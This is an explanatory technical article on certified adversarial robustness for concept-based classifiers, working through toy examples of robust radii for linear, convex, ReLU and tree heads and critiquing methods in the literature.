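# Provable robustness bounds for concept-based classifiers and other interpretable models

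## What is a concept-based classifier, and what would a robustness guarantee for it say?

A concept-based classifier is a machine-learning model that predicts a label in two stages. The first stage, the concept predictor, is usually a neural network that takes an image and scores each item on a list of human-readable concepts, such as "red wing" or "curved beak". The second stage, the head, uses those scores to predict a label, such as a species of bird. A robustness guarantee for such a model is a proof that its output stays the same under every change to its input up to a stated size. These changes include adversarial perturbations, which are deliberately chosen to alter the output and are often too small for a person to see.

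Most of the work concerns concept bottleneck models (CBMs), concept-based classifiers in which the label depends on the image only through the concept scores. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model as f(g(x)), where x is the image, g the concept predictor and f the head. Their general method turns almost any image network into a CBM by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty for wrong concepts. In their bird model, g is a large pretrained network and f is a single linear layer. For each species, the linear head multiplies each concept score by that species' weight for the concept, then adds up the products and a constant. It outputs the species with the highest total.

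The definitions below use a toy case with three concepts and two species. An image produces scores of 0.9 for red wing, 0.2 for curved beak and 0.7 for striped back. The weights are 2, −1 and 1 for species A and 1, 2 and 0 for species B, and the constants are zero. Species A gets 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.7 = 2.3 and species B gets 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, so the model outputs A.

People want such models because they can read the scores and correct them. In another example from Koh and colleagues, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur on a knee x-ray is an artefact can overwrite that score, and the head recomputes the severity grade. In their simulation, filling in the true values of two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grade that runs from 0 to 3. Their best CBM was slightly less accurate than a standard network of the same design, misclassifying 19.9% of test birds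 against 17.5%.

A readable layer in the middle of the model does not protect it from adversarial perturbations, because the concept predictor is still an ordinary deep network. Koh and colleagues did find that CBMs were more robust than a standard network to changes in background. They pasted birds onto new scenery so that each species had one type of background in training and a different one in testing. The CBMs misclassified 48 to 50% of the test images, compared with 63% for the standard network. But these backgrounds were not chosen adversarially, and Koh and colleagues warned that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help even with this kind of change. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared CBMs with standard classifiers under several kinds of change and concluded that interpretability and robustness are separate goals.

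### Attacks, certificates and the robust radius

A norm measures the size of a change by turning a list of changes into a single number. The L-infinity norm takes the largest individual change. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. When concepts are either present or absent, the natural measure is the number of concept flips, where a flip switches one concept from present to absent or the reverse.

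The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class, here 2.3 − 1.3 = 1.0. The label changes once the margin against some rival drops below zero. The robust radius is the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction, in a stated space and norm. The weights of A and B differ by 1, −3 and 1, so the margin shrinks by 1 for each unit of red wing lost, by 3 for each unit of curved beak gained, and by 1 for each unit of striped back lost. Three things an attacker might try:

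| Change to the concept scores | New margin | Label | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing from 0.9 to 0 | 0.1 | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Curved beak from 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.2 | B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All three by 0.21, each against A | −0.05 | B | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

Erasing the red wing fails. An attacker who tried nothing else might suppose that the prediction could withstand changes of 0.9, and would be wrong, since a change of 0.4 to the beak is enough. A successful attack bounds the robust radius from above: the L-infinity radius is at most 0.4 after the beak attack, and at most 0.21 after the combined one. A failed attack proves nothing, and neither do a thousand of them. (The table also shows why a radius means little without its norm. The combined attack is about half the size of the beak attack in L-infinity and more than half as large again in L1.)

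A lower bound on the radius requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change up to a stated size alters the prediction. In the toy case, if no score moves by more than 0.1, the margin falls by at most 0.1 × (1 + 3 + 1) = 0.5 and stays positive, so the radius is at least 0.1. The true radius is 0.2. For linear heads, a formula gives the smallest perturbation that changes the label (a closed-form attack), so the upper and lower bounds are equal.

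For deep networks, the lower and upper bounds on the radius usually do not meet. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that any successful attack gives an upper bound, but a lower bound is hard to obtain. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports both bounds for ten images of handwritten digits. For networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the certified lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper bound from attack. The sample is tiny and the methods are old, but it is still true that when the bounds differ, the true radius could lie anywhere between them.

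Some published numbers are estimates, not either kind of bound. Weng and colleagues' CLEVER score, for example, estimates a lower bound from a sample of gradients. The estimate may be good, but it could exceed the true radius, so it is not a certificate.

Researchers want proofs of robustness because defences that held against known attacks have often failed to hold up against later ones. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, describes a decade in which stronger or better-tuned attacks repeatedly weakened such defences. The tutorial also distinguishes being robust from being certifiable. An aggressively trained network may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because the distance to its decision boundary has a formula, but if its margins are small, its certified radii are small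 too. Many concept-based classifiers have a linear head, so the head's radius is easy to compute but may still be small.

Certification procedures can also be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic procedure never certifies a prediction that is not robust, while a probabilistic one may do so with some small probability. *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, includes this distinction in its definition of verification. Randomized smoothing, which averages a model's outputs over random noise and certifies the averaged model, is probabilistic.

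Certificates of this sort guarantee that a prediction stays the same, whether or not it is correct. If a model classifies a crow as a raven by a wide margin, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake throughout a neighbourhood of the image. Researchers therefore tend to report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for a stated size of change. This is itself a lower bound, as Brau and colleagues note, because some of the inputs without a certificate may be robust.

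### Where the adversary acts, and what stays fixed

The toy attacks all changed concept scores, which are one of four places where an adversary may act on a concept-based classifier. Published results differ in which of these the adversary is assumed to attack.

The most familiar adversary changes pixels. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) let it change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount, an L-infinity limit on the image. The adversary uses the model's concept scores and predicted label to search for a harmful change, but it can alter only the image, so it can affect the concept scores only through the concept predictor.

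An adversary may instead change the concept scores themselves. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, assumes scores between 0 and 1 and computes the smallest L2 change to them that makes the classifier predict a chosen wrong species. The formula takes a concept vector and returns a change to that vector, although the abstract describes these perturbations as operating on input pixels. The people who could make such a change include anyone with the access that a CBM is meant to give its users. For example, the interface through which a radiologist corrects a score also accepts a wrong correction. The meaning of a distance between scores depends on their scale. In the sequentially and jointly trained bird models of Koh and colleagues, the head receives logits, the unbounded numbers from which one computes probabilities, and a distance of 1 between logits is not equivalent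 to a distance of 1 between probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues move the adversary to an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into a picture. One adversary adds a change of bounded L2 size to the latent code. Another flips concepts in a layer inside the generator, with the size of the change measured by the number of flips, and the generator then produces a picture of the altered bird. In both cases the classifier receives a finished image. A certificate here covers only pictures that this generator can produce. Because the flips happen in the generator's concept layer, the classifier's own concept scores may or may not change to match.

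The last place an adversary can attack is the training data, by altering species labels or concept annotations before the model is trained. The size of the attack is the number of altered labels. A guarantee must cover every model that training could have produced from data within that number of changes, so unlike the other guarantees, it holds the test image fixed and lets the model vary.

A robustness guarantee may cover whether the label stays fixed, whether the concepts do, or both. Most of the robustness literature focuses on the label. Sinha and colleagues built attacks that erase concepts that were present, introduce ones that were not, or do both, without changing the predicted class. In their x-ray example, the score for bone spurs on the thigh bone goes from low to very high while the severity grade stays the same. A certificate for the grade would still be valid, but a doctor who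 reads the concepts might order treatment for a problem the patient does not have.

Stable concepts guarantee a stable label if the concept scores do not move at all, because a CBM computes the label from those scores alone, but the label can still change if "stable" means only that no concept crosses the threshold between absent and present. Suppose the threshold in the toy case is 0.5, and red wing falls to 0.55, curved beak rises to 0.45 and striped back falls to 0.55. Every concept stays on the side where it started, but species A now gets 1.2 and species B 1.45, so the label changes. A guarantee on yes-or-no concepts therefore carries over to the label only when the head receives yes-or-no concepts as input.

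A guarantee in one space also does not carry over to another. Suppose a certificate shows that no L2 change below 0.3 in the concept scores alters the species. If an invisible change to the pixels can push several scores from 0 to 1, that certificate does not protect against someone who edits images. Connecting the two spaces requires a bound on how far a pixel change can move the scores, for instance through the concept predictor's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. A standard network has such a constant, but its value after training is unknown. Brau and colleagues observe that the simple estimate, multiplying the constants of the layers, is typically far too large, which makes the certified pixel change correspondingly small. A pixel certificate likewise does not cover a user who overwrites a concept score by hand.

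### The bird dataset

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, CUB-200-2011. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and had crowdworkers annotate each one with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as the 15 attributes for belly colour. This grouping makes flips an awkward unit, because changing a black wing to a red one takes two flips, although a birdwatcher would call it one difference.

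The annotations are noisy, since a single crowdworker labelled the attributes of each image. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species, so if most crows are labelled as having black wings, all crows get that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that this vote marks as present in at least ten species. Later work has largely adopted this version, but Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the species-level labels agree with the annotations of individual images on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. When they trained classifiers on the per-image annotations alone, without the images, the best one named the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with the more than 70% reported for widely used concept models.

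Some of that difference may be real visual detail that a yes-or-no label cannot record. But when Saralajew and colleagues restricted each concept score to a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, the species accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, models with species-level labels tended to use the bird's head as a proxy for concepts about its body, wings and tail. So a bound on perturbations can certify that the "red wing" score will stay high, but it cannot show whether the score has much to do with the wing.

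Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that its images overlap with ImageNet, on which most of these networks are pretrained. This overlap may inflate both test accuracy and certified accuracy, but it does not make an individual certificate less valid.

Papers that use CUB often use different versions of it. Sridhar keeps all 312 attributes but only 15 of the 200 species. Zhang and colleagues by default keep 15 concepts (not 15 species) and test on generated images of birds instead of photographs. These choices change the numbers even before robustness is considered. Moving every concept score by 0.1 is an L2 change of 0.39 with 15 concepts, 1.06 with 112 and 1.77 with 312. A prediction among 15 species also has 14 rivals instead of 199, and removing rivals from a given head cannot shrink its robust radius.

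## How far must the concepts move before a linear head changes its answer?

A linear head changes its answer when its margin over some rival falls below zero, and each concept score raises or lowers that margin at a constant rate. The smallest label-changing move is therefore the distance from a point to a flat boundary, for which there is a short formula. Take a head with three concepts: black wing (c1), hooked beak (c2) and red wing (c3). The head predicts species A, and A's margin over species B is

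2c1 + c2 − 1.5c3 − 0.8.

Each coefficient is A's weight minus B's, so a black wing and a hooked beak count towards A and a red wing counts towards B. An image with scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.10 for these concepts has a margin of 1.9 + 0.8 − 0.15 − 0.8 = 1.75, and an attacker has to remove all of that margin to change the answer.

### Dividing the margin by a norm

Suppose the attacker can move each score by at most r, which is an L-infinity limit. The most damaging move lowers the first two scores by r and raises the third by r, which reduces A's margin by 2r + r + 1.5r = 4.5r. The margin of 1.75 therefore reaches zero at r = 1.75 / 4.5 = 0.389, and the label is safe for any smaller r.

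An L1 limit caps the total change across all concept scores. Lowering the black wing score reduces the margin by 2 per unit, more than changing any other score does, so the strongest attack changes only that score and the radius is 1.75 / 2 = 0.875. This case covers a user who overwrites a single score by hand. Setting the black wing to 0 changes its score by 0.95, which is enough to change the label. Setting the hooked beak to 0 leaves a margin of 0.95, and setting the red wing to 1 leaves 0.40, so neither mistake would change the label on its own.

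For L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps the loss at r times the Euclidean length of the coefficients, √(2² + 1² + 1.5²) = 2.69. The attacker reaches the cap by moving each score in proportion to its coefficient, so the radius is 1.75 / 2.69 = 0.65.

| Norm of the change | Most margin lost per unit | Robust radius | Scores after the smallest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 4.5 | 0.389 | 0.56, 0.41, 0.49 |
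| L2 | 2.69 | 0.650 | 0.47, 0.56, 0.46 |
| L1 | 2 | 0.875 | 0.075, 0.80, 0.10 |

The divisor is in each case a norm of the coefficients, known as the dual of the norm that measures the attack. L1 and L-infinity are each other's duals, and L2 is its own. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, extends the argument to the other Lp norms. For a linear head with any number of classes:

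robust radius = the minimum, over all rivals, of (margin over that rival) ÷ (dual norm of the difference in weights).

The inequality proves that no shorter change can remove the margin, which makes the formula a certificate. The explicit move shows that a change of that length does remove it, which makes the formula an attack as well. (At exactly that length the two classes tie, so a real attack has to go very slightly further.)

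The division matters because a margin has no fixed scale. Multiplying every weight and constant in the head by ten raises the margin in the example to 17.5 and makes the model's probabilities much more extreme, but it doesn't move the boundary or change any of the three radii.

The runner-up is not always the nearest rival. Suppose A's margin over another species, C, is 1.5c1 − 0.225. For the same image this is 1.2, so C is the runner-up and B is third. But C's weights differ from A's only on the black wing, so its distance is 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8 in all three norms. B is therefore nearer in L2 and L-infinity, and C is nearer in L1. Finding the nearest boundary requires checking every rival. No other class can overtake A on the way to that boundary, because its own boundary would then be nearer.

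These ideas come from outside the work on concept models. The distance from a point to a plane is textbook geometry, and *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) used it to measure the adversarial robustness of two-class linear classifiers. The paper averaged this distance over the data, whereas the margin of a support vector machine is the smallest such distance over the training points. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the version for several classes and other norms. It treats the inputs that receive a given label as a polyhedron, and the smallest attack as a projection onto its nearest face. The DeepFool attack on deep networks repeats this step on successive linear approximations, then lengthens the resulting perturbation by 2% to cross the decision boundary.

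Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a lower bound on the distance an input must move before a differentiable classifier changes its answer. The bound's divisor is the largest dual norm of the difference between two classes' gradients anywhere near the input. In a linear classifier that difference is the same everywhere, so the bound reduces to the formula above and equals the true distance. The simplest version of Sridhar's attack on concept scores is the L2 formula of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for a single rival class, with a small constant added to break the tie.

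### Counting flips

When a head takes yes-or-no concepts, the radius is a whole number of flips. Suppose the image in the example has a black wing, a hooked beak and no red wing, giving the concept vector (1, 1, 0) and a margin over B of 2.2. Erasing the black wing lowers the margin by 2, adding a red wing lowers it by 1.5, and erasing the hooked beak lowers it by 1. Even the most harmful single flip, erasing the black wing, leaves a margin of 0.2, so the prediction is certified against any one flip. Erasing the black wing and adding a red one brings the margin to −1.3, so the radius is two flips.

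The general method is greedy. It ranks the flips by how much each lowers the margin, then applies them from largest to smallest until the label changes. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that this gives the exact minimum number of flips for a two-class linear classifier. Each flip changes the margin by an amount that does not depend on the other flips, so no set of k flips can lower the margin more than the k most harmful ones. They studied the problem as a way to explain a model's decision by finding the fewest changes that would alter it. For a linear head, that number is the robust radius. They also showed that the problem is NP-complete for neural networks, so no efficient general method is known or expected.

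With more than two species, each rival requires its own count. At (1, 1, 0), for example, A's margin over species C is 1.275, and erasing the black wing alone lowers it to −0.225. A head that includes C therefore has a radius of one flip at this point and can no longer be certified against one flip.

The greedy count treats every flip separately, so changing a black wing to red counts as two flips. In the example, those two flips change the label from A to B, so a certificate against one flip does not cover a change of wing colour. Changes within a group of attributes, such as wing colour, can also be counted exactly, because the margin is a sum of contributions from separate groups. The method finds the replacement in each group that lowers the margin most, then applies these replacements in order, starting with the largest reduction.

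This shortcut fails under more complicated restrictions, such as rules about which combinations of attributes real birds can have. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) deals with a similar problem, finding the easiest changes to a person's features that would reverse a linear classifier's decision. It uses integer programming, a general search over discrete options, with a measure of difficulty that rises steeply as a feature approaches the top of its range in the population. The number of flips computed without the restrictions is still a valid lower bound, because forbidding some changes can never reduce the number an attacker needs.

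The flip certificate of Zhang and colleagues comes from randomized smoothing instead. They flip each concept in their image generator at random, with a fixed probability such as 10%, and certify that the label the classifier gives most often will survive a certain number of flips. They need the extra machinery because an image generator and a deep network lie between the flipped concepts and the label, so the effect of one flip depends on the others. A linear head that reads the concepts directly needs no sampling. (Even in their setting, with 15 concepts there are only 575 ways to make between one and three flips, so for small budgets one could simply try them all.)

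### What an exact radius is good for

Finding the smallest adversarial change is intractable for most classifiers, but not for a linear head. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes the problem as non-convex and NP-hard for any non-trivial classifier, and exact methods as too computationally demanding for large, normally trained networks.

The formula also takes little computation. A head for 200 species has 19,900 pairs of classes, and the norm of each pair's weight difference depends only on the head, so the norms need computing only once. The exact radius for a new image then takes 199 subtractions and 199 divisions on top of the ordinary prediction. The radius is a ratio of smooth functions of the weights, except where the nearest rival switches, so a training procedure can compute its gradient and try to increase the radius, as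 Sridhar's defence does.

The exact minimum can also be used to check other methods. In the running example, an attack has a bug if it reports changing the label with an L2 change below 0.65, and so does a certification procedure that reports a radius above 0.65. An attack that finds no change smaller than 0.9 works but searches poorly. This check is rarely available for deep networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with an older attack, the fast gradient sign method, on six image networks, and the older attack's changes were on average 3.5 to 25 times as large. Anyone relying on the older attack would have thought the networks far more robust than they were. But DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the minimum either, so the true minimum might be smaller still, by an unknown amount.

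Random testing does especially badly by this standard. In the three-concept example, a change in a random direction, twice as long as the smallest L2 attack, crosses the boundary a quarter of the time. With 112 concepts, the chance that a random change twice as long as the distance to a given boundary will cross it is below one in ten million. Fawzi and colleagues proved more generally that the random noise a two-class linear classifier can tolerate exceeds the worst-case change by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of inputs. In their test of a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten fours from fives, with every image scaled to length 1, the smallest adversarial change averaged 0.08. Random noise had to reach 0.97 before more than 1% of the samples changed the label.

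The nearest training image of the other digit was 0.72 away on average, nine times the distance to the classifier's boundary. Fawzi and colleagues also showed that if two classes are equally common and a linear classifier makes no mistakes, its average L2 radius is at most half the distance between the two class averages.

Under the majority-vote labels that Koh and colleagues introduced for the bird dataset, every image of a species has the same annotated concepts. Two species that differ in four concepts are an L2 distance of 2 apart, so a head that classifies both correctly from the annotated concepts has an average radius of at most 1 across the two. Similarly, the head cannot certify two flips around both species, because a concept vector halfway between them would then need both labels. These limits apply to any head, linear or not, because they follow from which concepts the annotators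 recorded.

### When scores must stay between 0 and 1

The formula assumes that the attacker can move a score to any value, which is correct when the head takes unbounded logits. But many heads take scores between 0 and 1, and then the smallest attack in the formula may be impossible. All three attacks in the table stay within these limits, but the L1 attack on (1, 1, 0) does not. If that head accepts fractional scores, the margin over B is 2.2 and the formula gives a radius of 2.2 / 2 = 1.1, which would take the black-wing score to −0.1. Stopping at 0 uses a change of 1 and leaves a margin of 0.2. The next best target is the red-wing score, which reduces the margin by 1.5 per unit, so the attacker must change it by 0.2 / 1.5 = 0.133. The true radius is therefore 1.133.

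The formula still gives a valid lower bound, because limits on the scores only remove options from the attacker. But the bound is no longer always exact, and the true radius can exceed it by much more than in this case. If the constant in the example were +1.6 instead of −0.8, the margin would stay positive even in the worst case, with no black wing, no hooked beak and a full red wing (−1.5 + 1.6 = 0.1). No permitted scores would then change the label to B, but the formula would still give finite radii for the original image, such as 2.075 in L1.

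A rough check is to compare the L2 radius from the formula with √K, the largest possible L2 change to K scores between 0 and 1. This limit is 10.6 for 112 concepts and 17.7 for 312. If the radius is above the limit, no possible change to the scores can alter the label, so in both cases a model with a radius of 2,000 is no safer than one with a radius of 20.

Computing the attack from the formula and then clipping any out-of-range scores can make a prediction look more robust than it is. In the example, clipping −0.1 to 0 leaves the margin at 0.2, so the attack fails. Hein and Andriushchenko noted that the main attacks of the time clipped scores this way, and they gave exact algorithms for all three norms. Their L2 algorithm moves every score in proportion to its coefficient, holds a score fixed once it reaches 0 or 1, and keeps moving the others until the margin is gone. It only has to sort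 the concepts by when they reach their limits, so it takes little longer than reading through them. For a head with many classes, the exact radius is the smallest result from running the algorithm against each rival class.

### Forcing a chosen species

An attacker may want one particular wrong label, for example to have a malignant lesion classified as benign rather than as another malignant type. The formula gives the distance to the boundary between the current class and the target, but a third class may outscore both there. The target must outscore every other class, which gives one inequality per class. Finding the shortest change that satisfies them all is a quadratic program, because it minimises a squared length and the inequalities are linear. DeepFool has no targeted version, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). *Robust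 Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) solves a convex program of this kind for linear classifiers, with further constraints that keep each input between 0 and 1.

Sridhar sets up the quadratic program correctly, though without limits on the scores, but gives a wrong closed-form solution. It multiplies the vector of required gains by the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of the matrix of weight differences. The pseudoinverse gives the shortest solution to a system of equations, or the closest fit if the system has no solution. The program's constraints are inequalities, however, and treating them as equations requires each to hold exactly, even those that the target class already satisfies by more than required.

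The problem arises with just two concepts. Let d1 and d2 be the changes to their scores, and suppose the target class needs d1 ≥ 1 to tie with the current class and d2 ≥ −1 to avoid falling behind a third class, which it already leads by 1. The shortest solution is (1, 0), with length 1. The pseudoinverse returns (1, −1), with length 1.41, because it treats both inequalities as equalities and so lowers the second score until the target's lead over the third class is gone.

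The same thing happens in the running example when the attacker targets B and species C is also present. The L2 attack of length 0.65 is enough, since it ties B with A and leaves C 0.48 behind. The pseudoinverse solution requires a three-way tie, so its change has length 0.80, which is 24% longer than necessary.

The pseudoinverse formula is sometimes right. If the target trailed the third class by 0.5, the second condition would be d2 ≥ 0.5, so the simple attack (1, 0) would fail and the pseudoinverse would correctly return (1, 0.5). The formula gives the shortest change when every inequality holds with equality at that change. One can check this by writing the formula's answer as a weighted sum of the rows of the matrix, one row per rival. If any weight is negative, the answer reduces the target's lead over a rival it had already beaten, and a shorter change exists.

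The effect on the published numbers depends on how many species and concepts there are. Sridhar uses 15 species and 312 concepts, which gives 14 equations in 312 unknowns. Such a system normally has an exact solution, so the attack reaches the target class. But the length of that solution is only an upper bound on the minimum, so it can make the model look more robust than it is. All 200 species and the usual 112 concepts would give 199 equations in 112 unknowns. That system normally has no exact solution, and the pseudoinverse's least-squares solution might not change the label. For example, with one concept and the conditions d ≥ 1 and d ≥ −1, the pseudoinverse averages 1 and −1 and returns 0, which fails the first condition.

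Sridhar measures robustness by the smallest attack over all possible targets, which can be found without the quadratic program. The rival class with the nearest boundary requires the smallest attack, and no other class can have a higher score at that point. For unbounded scores, the single-rival formula, minimised over targets, therefore gives the exact L2 radius. Sridhar's algorithm computes both solutions and returns the pseudoinverse one by default, with the single-rival formula as a faster alternative.

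## Which bounds exist when the head is a tree, a set of prototypes or a neural network?

The exact radius for a linear head can be computed because each concept changes the margin at a constant rate. In a neural network that rate varies from point to point, and a decision tree's output changes in jumps. Sridhar proposes to linearise non-linear heads, replacing each with the linear function that has the same values and slopes at the image's concept scores. The linear function's radius can be larger than the true radius, even for a head with a single concept, so it is not the "conservative" lower bound that Sridhar claims.

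Suppose the margin is 1 − 0.5u − u², where u is the change in the concept's score. Linearising the margin at u = 0 gives 1 − 0.5u, which reaches zero at u = 2, but the true margin reaches zero at u = 0.78. A certificate based on the linearised head would therefore extend to more than two and a half times the distance at which the label changes.

Sridhar argues that, by Taylor's theorem, the error of a linear approximation shrinks with the square of the change. This is true for smooth heads, but it only makes the error small when the change is small, and it doesn't determine the error's sign. Here the error is exactly u², which is 0.01 at u = 0.1 but 0.61 at the real boundary, and the approximation always overestimates the margin. Sridhar also reports that attacks computed from linear heads were more than 85% effective against non-linear ones, but successful attacks can't support a claim about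 a lower bound.

### Bounding the curvature

To repair the certificate, one needs a limit on how quickly the slope can change. Suppose the margin starts at m with a slope of size s, and its second derivative is never below −K. A change of size r then leaves a margin of at least m − sr − Kr²/2, which stays positive up to

r = (√(s² + 2Km) − s) ÷ K.

In the example m = 1, s = 0.5 and K = 2, so the formula gives 0.78, the true distance. With many concepts, s is the L2 length of the gradient and −K is a lower bound on the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The certified radius depends heavily on how tight that bound is. If one could prove only that K is at most 20 in the example, the radius would fall to 0.29, and with K = 200 it would be 0.10.

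*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) derives curvature bounds for networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid. These bounds make the certification problem convex, so a solver can find its global optimum. A solution on the decision boundary is provably the nearest adversarial example, and the upper and lower bounds on the radius are then equal. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this happened in 44%, 23% and 20% of cases for networks with two, three and four layers.

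Ordinary training can leave the curvature bounds so large that the certificates are useless, especially in deep networks, so Singla and Feizi penalised the bound during training. The three networks reached certified accuracies of 69.8%, 57.8% and 53.2%, compared with about 45% for networks trained with interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values through each layer.

These certificates cover changes to pixels because the networks take pixels as input. Applied to the head of a concept-based classifier, the same method would cover only changes to the concept scores. It should work better on a head with one hidden layer than on a deep image network, because such a head needs only the simplest version of the curvature bound. That version doesn't apply to the common ReLU activation, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, because ReLU's slope jumps at zero.

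### Convex heads protect one class

Sridhar's claim is correct when the margin is convex. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so linearising the margin gives a lower bound on the radius. The margin in the example is concave, which is why linearisation overestimated the radius.

The margin of the rival class over the original one is u² + 0.5u − 1, which is convex. At u = 2 the model predicts the rival with a margin of 4 and a slope of 4.5, so the linearised radius is 4 / 4.5 = 0.89. The true distance back to the boundary is larger, at 1.22, so this certificate is valid. Only a linear function is both convex and concave, so this kind of certificate can be valid for at most one class of a non-linear two-class head.

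Pfrommer (2023), in *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks*, argues that one class is often enough. Spammers want a filter to pass their spam as legitimate mail and have no interest in the reverse mistake. Similarly, a skin-lesion classifier might need a guarantee only when it predicts "malignant". A feature-convex network first applies a simple feature map φ to the input x, then a convex network g, whose output is positive for the sensitive class. For such inputs,

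certified radius = g(φ(x)) ÷ (Lip(φ) × dual norm of the gradient of g at φ(x)).

Lip(φ) is the feature map's Lipschitz constant in the chosen norm. The formula is otherwise the same as for a linear head, with the gradient replacing the difference in weights. The calculation works for every Lp norm and takes one forward and one backward pass, which together take milliseconds. Pfrommer says that randomized smoothing and interval bound propagation usually take several seconds, even for small networks, and describes the new certificates as competitive in L1 and comparable in L2 and L-infinity.

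Convexity restricts what the network can learn. Without a feature map, all inputs in the non-sensitive class have to lie in a single convex region. When trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a convex network without a feature map reached only 73.4% accuracy on its own training images. Pfrommer and colleagues proved that some convex network classifies all of these images correctly, but they didn't find a way to train one.

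The guarantee covers changes to the raw inputs because Lip(φ) is known. In a concept bottleneck model, the concept predictor would replace φ, and its Lipschitz constant would not be known. The bound would have to omit that factor, so it would cover only changes to the concept scores.

### Heads made of linear pieces

A ReLU network is linear within any region where the same units are active, so the linear formula is correct if the nearest decision boundary lies in the same region as the input. Otherwise the formula can overestimate or underestimate the margin. Exact verification has to consider the other regions too. Faster methods replace the network with a simpler approximation that may underestimate the margin but never overestimates it.

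Interval bound propagation can certify a smaller radius than the true one because it computes the range of each hidden unit separately. Suppose a head has two hidden units and the margin 1 − 2·ReLU(u) − 2·ReLU(−u), with u = 0 at the original input. Only one unit can be active at a time, so the margin is 1 − 2|u| and the true radius is 0.5. If u changes by up to r, each unit can output anything from 0 to r. Interval bound propagation combines the worst cases for both units, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 4r on the margin and a certified radius of only 0.25.

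A linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on u. It bounds the two units from above by the straight lines (r + u)/2 and (r − u)/2, which add up to r whatever u is. This gives a minimum margin of 1 − 2r and recovers the true radius. (Relaxations are rarely exact in larger networks, where the errors accumulate from layer to layer.)

Mixed-integer programming gives the exact answer by using a yes-or-no variable for whether each unit is active. Fifty units have about 10¹⁵ on-off patterns, although a solver can rule out most of them without checking each one. Voráček and Hein (2022) note in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* that finding the exact smallest perturbation is feasible only for relatively small networks. But a head with 112 concepts and a few dozen hidden units is small compared with image networks, so exact verification may well be practical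 for the head even when it is infeasible for the concept predictor.

### Trees and additive models

The exact radius is easy to compute for a decision tree. Each leaf corresponds to a box in concept space, and the radius is the distance to the nearest box with a different label. Linearisation is useless here because the tree's output is constant almost everywhere, so the slope is zero and the formula returns an infinite radius.

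Suppose a tree first checks whether the black-wing score is above 0.5. If it is, the tree predicts species A when the hooked-beak score is above 0.6 and species C otherwise. If it isn't, the tree predicts B when the red-wing score is above 0.4 and A otherwise. The tree classifies the image from the previous section, with scores of 0.95 for black wing, 0.80 for hooked beak and 0.10 for red wing, as A. Reaching the C box takes a change of 0.2 to the hooked-beak score. Reaching the B box takes changes of 0.45 to black wing and 0.3 to red wing, which is a distance of 0.45 in L-infinity, 0.54 in L2 and 0.75 in L1. The radius is therefore 0.2 in all three norms. For yes-or-no concepts, the distance to a box is the number of concepts whose values fall outside its limits.

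This takes one pass through the leaves and stays exact when scores must lie between 0 and 1. For a decision stump, a tree with one test, the radius is just the distance from the score to the threshold. These guarantees cover the tree's inputs, which may be raw measurements such as age and blood pressure or only concept scores from a neural network.

An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, so its regions are intersections of boxes, one from each tree. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of leaves, although many of these are impossible. Exact methods again use mixed-integer programs, which, according to Voráček and Hein, do not scale well. A lower bound that is quick to compute adds up the outputs of each tree's most harmful leaf within distance r. It can be too pessimistic, because the most harmful leaves of two trees may require contradictory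 scores. Newer papers on these models include *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026), which takes a symbolic approach, and *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025).

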